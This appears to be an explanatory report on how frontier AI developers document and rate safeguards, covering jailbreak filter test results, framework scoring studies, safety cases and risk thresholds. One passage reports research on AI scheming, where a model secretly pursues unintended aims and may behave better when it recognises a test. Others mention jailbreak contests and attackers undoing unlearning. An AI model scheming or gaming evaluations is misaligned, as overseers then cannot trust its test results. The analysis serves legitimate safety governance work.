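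Four of the 14 fields are blank and four are partly blank. The row also mixes two versions of the filters, so the 4.4% success rate for these prompts may not hold for the newer one. A developer that kept such a register would need to update the whole row, or add a new one, with each version.

The blanks probably have different explanations. Somebody at Anthropic must run the filters, so the owner presumably exists but has not been named publicly. The tolerance, more likely, has not been set, since frontier developers have generally not defined what probability of catastrophe they would consider unacceptable.

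Before-and-after results also exist for a safeguard on a model's own conduct. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts, reduced the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Recording this in a register as a tenfold reduction in real use would be risky, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

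### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

In a December 2025 study, researchers scored the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company got 0% if its framework did not mention the subject, 50% for a decent account with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Saying that the company "will" do something earned a higher score than saying that it "may". One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

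The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight:

| Group | Median | Best company | All leading practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

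The researchers calculated the scores in the last column for an imaginary company that matched the highest score any real company got on each criterion. Its overall score of 54% is three times the median, so most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by adopting commitments that others have already published. Carrying out those commitments might be harder, and a practice that suits one company may not suit another.

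On individual criteria, no company scored above 25% for proving that its safeguards against misuse met the standard it had set. Measures to prevent loss of human control over a model scored lowest, with a median of 6%. Companies also wrote less about checking that safeguards keep working (highest score 43%) than about checking what models can do (highest score 64%).

The researchers also found that no company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's August 2025 policy, which says its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. Perhaps the researchers thought the policy was too vague about how testers should make the requests, but a tester could still check the figure.

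These scores measure what the frameworks contain, not whether the processes are good or the companies follow them. The researchers did not count system cards, which contain many of the published test results. They also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so its 34% does not reflect the changes in version 3.0. The group behind the study had helped G42, of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%.

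The study also does not measure how far AI lags behind other fields, because nobody scored a bank or a nuclear operator on the same criteria. The ANAO's published register, which leaves out controls, would probably score 0% on many of those criteria.

The companies look better when only the topics their policies cover are counted. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of the same twelve companies' policies, finds that all twelve cover accountability and nine cover how often the company will evaluate its models. But seven of the twelve scored 10% or less for evaluation frequency in the December study, so at least four companies mention the subject while committing to very little.

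### Grades from an advocacy body

The Future of Life Institute looks at a wider range of evidence, including system cards, safety benchmarks and companies' answers to a survey. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Five of the companies are also in the December study:

| Company | Framework score, December study | Overall grade, Summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Grade for information sharing |
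|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | B- |
| xAI | 16% | F | D | D |

Of the other four, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of the four had published a safety framework.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grades for information sharing, which fits the comparison with other fields. Their worst grades were for preparing to manage extreme risks from future AI systems, and no company got above a D+ there. The experts also found almost no independent review of companies' safety evaluations, and thought that thresholds for stronger safeguards were rarely numerical.

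The institute's policy aims affect the index. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company could have excellent safeguards and still disagree with the call. The institute also chose the experts who graded the companies, although it let them decide how much weight to give each indicator.

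The index and the December study are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used indicators and evidence from the group that carried out the study when grading safety frameworks, although the institute's own experts assigned the grades. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker support than agreement between separate investigations.

Small differences in either set of results mean little. If all 65 criteria in the December study counted equally, OpenAI could close its one-point gap with Anthropic by raising its score from 25% to 50% on three of them. In the index, OpenAI's average of 2.28 appears as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text, because it is just below the 2.3 that a C+ normally requires.

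The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have set up a durable alternative.

### Is the evidence too thin, or do developers neglect known practice?

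Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that AI developers often can't document the reliability of their safeguards as confidently as engineers in older fields can. Those engineers know the limits of many of their controls from long use. Many AI safeguards are new, and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions.

AI developers have plenty of tests. Anthropic tried 10,000 attack prompts on its filters, whereas a fuel depot with five switches would need 23 years without a failure to support a claim of a modest failure rate. But developers lack evidence that their tests resemble what real attackers will do, and that the results will hold for the next model.

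Ziosi and colleagues give the example of machine unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous abilities from a model after training. Unlearning suppresses these abilities in most situations, but attackers can often restore them with the right prompts or a little more training. A success rate measured in ordinary use could therefore be accurate but misleading to anyone worried about attackers. In one public competition, participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies.

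Older fields have less evidence than this contrast suggests. Many of the fuel depots' studies used the standard failure probability for an operator's response to an alarm, without checking it at the depots themselves. The main difference may be that engineers have agreed on default figures to use when data are missing, and AI developers have not.

Feakins and colleagues put more of the blame on neglect of known practice. They work in safety assurance, where a safety case is an argument that engineers build up from the start of a design until the system is retired. An aircraft engine's safety depends on decisions engineers make throughout its development, and testing the finished engine is only one step. They think AI developers tend to start safety cases when the model is nearly ready, and to argue mainly that the tests found nothing wrong. These cases can leave out earlier decisions that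 affected the risk, such as whether to remove weapons material from the training data.

Both explanations seem right, but for different fields in the register row. Anthropic could publish the name of the filters' owner without any new research. The December study supports this view of governance, since a company that copied every leading practice would score 75% in that area, while the median score is 20%. Setting a tolerance and showing that a filter meets it is harder. Even with every leading practice, a company would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks, which suggests that no company yet has good methods for others to copy.

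Ziosi and colleagues make a similar division. They class the difficulty of describing how well safeguards work as a lack of scientific or technical consensus, and the shortage of truly independent assessment as a failure to carry out what people already agree on.

Some companies have made their records less specific, and neither explanation fully accounts for this. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber-attack tests exceeded the draft thresholds. Google DeepMind named the internal councils that would review its decisions in one version of its framework, but referred only to an "appropriate governance function" in the next.

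These companies did not clearly justify the changes in wording, so readers can't tell whether the companies had learned that the old wording was wrong, or whether their internal practice changed. By contrast, Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

Competition is another likely cause. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute complained that developers no longer treat strict rules as necessary when competitors don't follow similar ones. Competition can also distort the record of risk. Some developers measure only how much riskier a new model is than their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then rise unnoticed, because each increase looks small.

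### A required result for each safeguard

A framework that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025 would fill in the "required performance" field. It adapts methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI, and the December study's criteria come from it. The framework pairs two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model is, for example whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, such as the share of attacks that get through. Once a model crosses the risk threshold, the safeguard has to meet a threshold that the developer set in advance. If it can't, the developer pauses development until the safeguards are good enough.

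If Anthropic had required that fewer than 1% of attack prompts succeed, the 4.4% result would have been a clear failure, with no need to debate whether it was "adequate". To show with 90% confidence that a better filter met the requirement, a tester would need about 230 blocked attempts in a row, which is easy with software.

The 1% is much harder to justify. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to cause a catastrophe with a model's help. Each has a 1% chance of succeeding if the model has no filter, and no chance without the model. The expected number of catastrophes with no filter is then 0.1 a year. If the developer's tolerance is 0.001 a year, the filter has to stop 99% of these people.

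A filter that stops 99% of prompts would stop a smaller share of people because, as with xAI's limit of 1 in 20, each person can try more than once. If attempts succeed independently, stopping 99% of people who each try 100 prompts means letting through only about one prompt in 10,000. Showing with 90% confidence that a filter meets that limit would take about 23,000 blocked attempts in a row.

All these inputs are made up, and nobody knows how many people would try. But the calculation shows which figures a developer would need for its threshold to be meaningful. It also shows why a developer might want several safeguards, since the filter would have fewer attempts to stop if the company noticed and banned people after five suspicious prompts. OpenAI's framework distinguishes between resisting attacks, monitoring how people use a model and restricting access to trusted users, but it doesn't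 set numerical targets for them.

AI developers usually define only part of their risk tolerance. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such a harm would be acceptable. Without stating this probability, a developer could still adopt a threshold for its filters, and outsiders could check whether it met that threshold. But they could not tell whether meeting it made the risk acceptable.

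A required result also gives the developer a reason to choose easy tests. If a model must meet a 1% threshold before it goes on sale, someone outside the team that wants to release it should choose the attack prompts.

### A recorded decision to accept what remains

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers record more about their decisions. Developers would write safety cases documenting everything they did to reduce a risk, and a named risk owner would decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

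They illustrate this with a model that can help people make weapons. The developer can't remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds deliberative alignment. The risk owner may then accept that training on human feedback has made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

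The example shows a side effect, sycophancy, that an ordinary register row could easily miss. The safeguards were meant to reduce a different risk, that the model helps somebody make a weapon. The owner would have to decide whether to accept the remainder of that risk as well as the side effect, and the record should show both decisions.

This proposal needs no new research, and other fields already do something similar. For example, when the ANAO's executive board accepts a risk above tolerance, it has to record that in its minutes. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders are already responsible for accepting residual risks, so they would mainly have to publish who accepted each one and why.

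If the ANAO accepts the risk of a poor audit opinion, much of the damage would fall on the ANAO itself, but if an AI developer accepts a small risk of a pandemic, nearly everyone who could be harmed is outside the company. Requiring a signature makes somebody accountable but gives those people no say in the decision. In some older industries, regulators can examine and challenge safety cases.

Deciding when to stop reducing the risk is also a problem. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the expected harm might seem infinite. They suggest the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company can stop when further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm counted as infinite, the company could never stop, because no cost would be too great. To use the rule, the risk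 owner would have to put a limit on the harm, and that judgement belongs in the record too.

Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI, because safety cases work best when engineers understand the system and can list its risks. A polished argument about known risks could create false confidence about unknown ones. This is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof that a model is safe. It is a weaker reason not to record who accepted a known risk, since otherwise somebody usually accepts the risk anyway, without a record.

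### Would a rating add anything?

The "effectiveness rating" field is still blank. A reader who tried to fill it in from Anthropic's published results could defend very different grades:

| Standard | Published result | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| University of Cape Town's scale, where 90% or more is "very good" | Filters cut successful attack prompts by about 95% | Very good |
| Fewer than 1% of attack prompts succeed | 4.4% succeeded | Fails |
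| No universal jailbreak in a public contest | One of 339 people found one | Fails |
| Enough delay for staff to notice an attack | Contest results do not show whether staff would notice in time | Not known |

The first rating is the most precise and probably the least useful. If a register showed "95% effective", readers might cut their estimate of the risk of a biological attack by 95%, although the figure applies to software-generated prompts from early 2025. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence supports, especially when organisations use them to compare different kinds of risk.

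A rating could add the developer's own judgement to the test results. Anthropic's figures do not show whether the company considers 4.4% good enough, or for which models. The company could rate the control "adequate against casual misuse; not shown to stop a skilled attacker with several days; January 2026 version only". An outsider could then disagree with the rating, or point out that a newer model needs a new rating.
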